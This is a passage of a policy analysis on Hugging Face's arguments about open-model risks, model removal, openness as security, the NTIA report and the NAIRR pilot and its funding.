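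This is a good framework, but its conclusions can change. Filters may improve, and a model that can help a small group do something previously beyond it has a much larger marginal risk than a model that writes propaganda. Hugging Face's point about hostile states does not apply to such groups. The company also conceded that existing tests were too immature for deciding which models needed stricter rules, which is as much a reason to doubt confident claims of safety as confident claims of danger.

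The lag between a closed model and an open equivalent also matters, because it gives governments time to see what a new capability does before everyone can download it. Withers expected rising costs and secrecy to lengthen this lag. Hugging Face wrote in 2025 that open models had caught up with closed ones and in some cases passed them, but its evidence was inconsistent. In March it said its small OlympicCoder model beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at coding, and in May it said the model beat the older Claude 3.5. At the end of 2026 the best open models were still some months behind closed ones.

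Hugging Face relied on control of its own platform to deal with models already in circulation. It could add warnings, restrict access or remove a model, and it had acted against a model that disproportionately produced harassing text. Removing a model makes it harder to find but does not delete existing copies. The company acknowledged that removal would not work for models that people pass directly from one computer to another.

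By 2025 Hugging Face was presenting openness as a security advantage. An agency can run an open model on a machine with no internet connection, which keeps sensitive data in the building, and can inspect the model more thoroughly if its developers have published the training data. These are real benefits for users such as a hospital or a defence laboratory, but they don't answer the security case against open models, which is mainly about protecting people other than the user.

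NTIA received 332 comments (NTIA, 2024) and published its report in July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them for now. If the Department of Energy adopted Hugging Face's 2026 proposal, it would also have to decide whether to restrict open models, though on a smaller scale. The proposal's "tiered, risk-based exceptions" would have to identify a dangerous model before release, but Hugging Face did not define the tiers.

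### The NAIRR pilot

NSF launched a NAIRR pilot in 2024 to expand researchers' and educators' access to computing power and data, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). Hugging Face was among the companies that joined as partners. In March 2025 it wrote that its "active participation" had demonstrated the pilot's value and urged the government to implement the NAIRR fully, but it gave no details of its contribution.

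Hugging Face said the pilot grew from 35 projects to more than 600 in a year, and took this as a sign of how much demand appears when barriers fall. The 35 projects were the pilot's first batch, so steep growth was likely in any case. The number of qualified applicants the pilot turned away would better measure unmet demand.

A permanent NAIRR needs a legal basis, an operator and steady funding. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to establish the NAIRR in law, and reintroduced the bill in 2025. NSF also invited proposals in 2025 for an organisation to run a NAIRR operations centre, similar to the management entity in the Task Force's plan. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in January the House passed spending bills that largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science and supported shared research infrastructure for AI.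 Such infrastructure includes more than the NAIRR, and the bills set annual budgets, whereas Hugging Face had requested permanent funding.

Hugging Face continued to make its case for public compute when it responded to a White House call for comments on science policy in December 2025 and to a related Energy Department call the following month. The White House call drew more than 12,000 comments, according to the American Institute of Physics. The earlier call for comments on the NAIRR interim report had drawn about two dozen.
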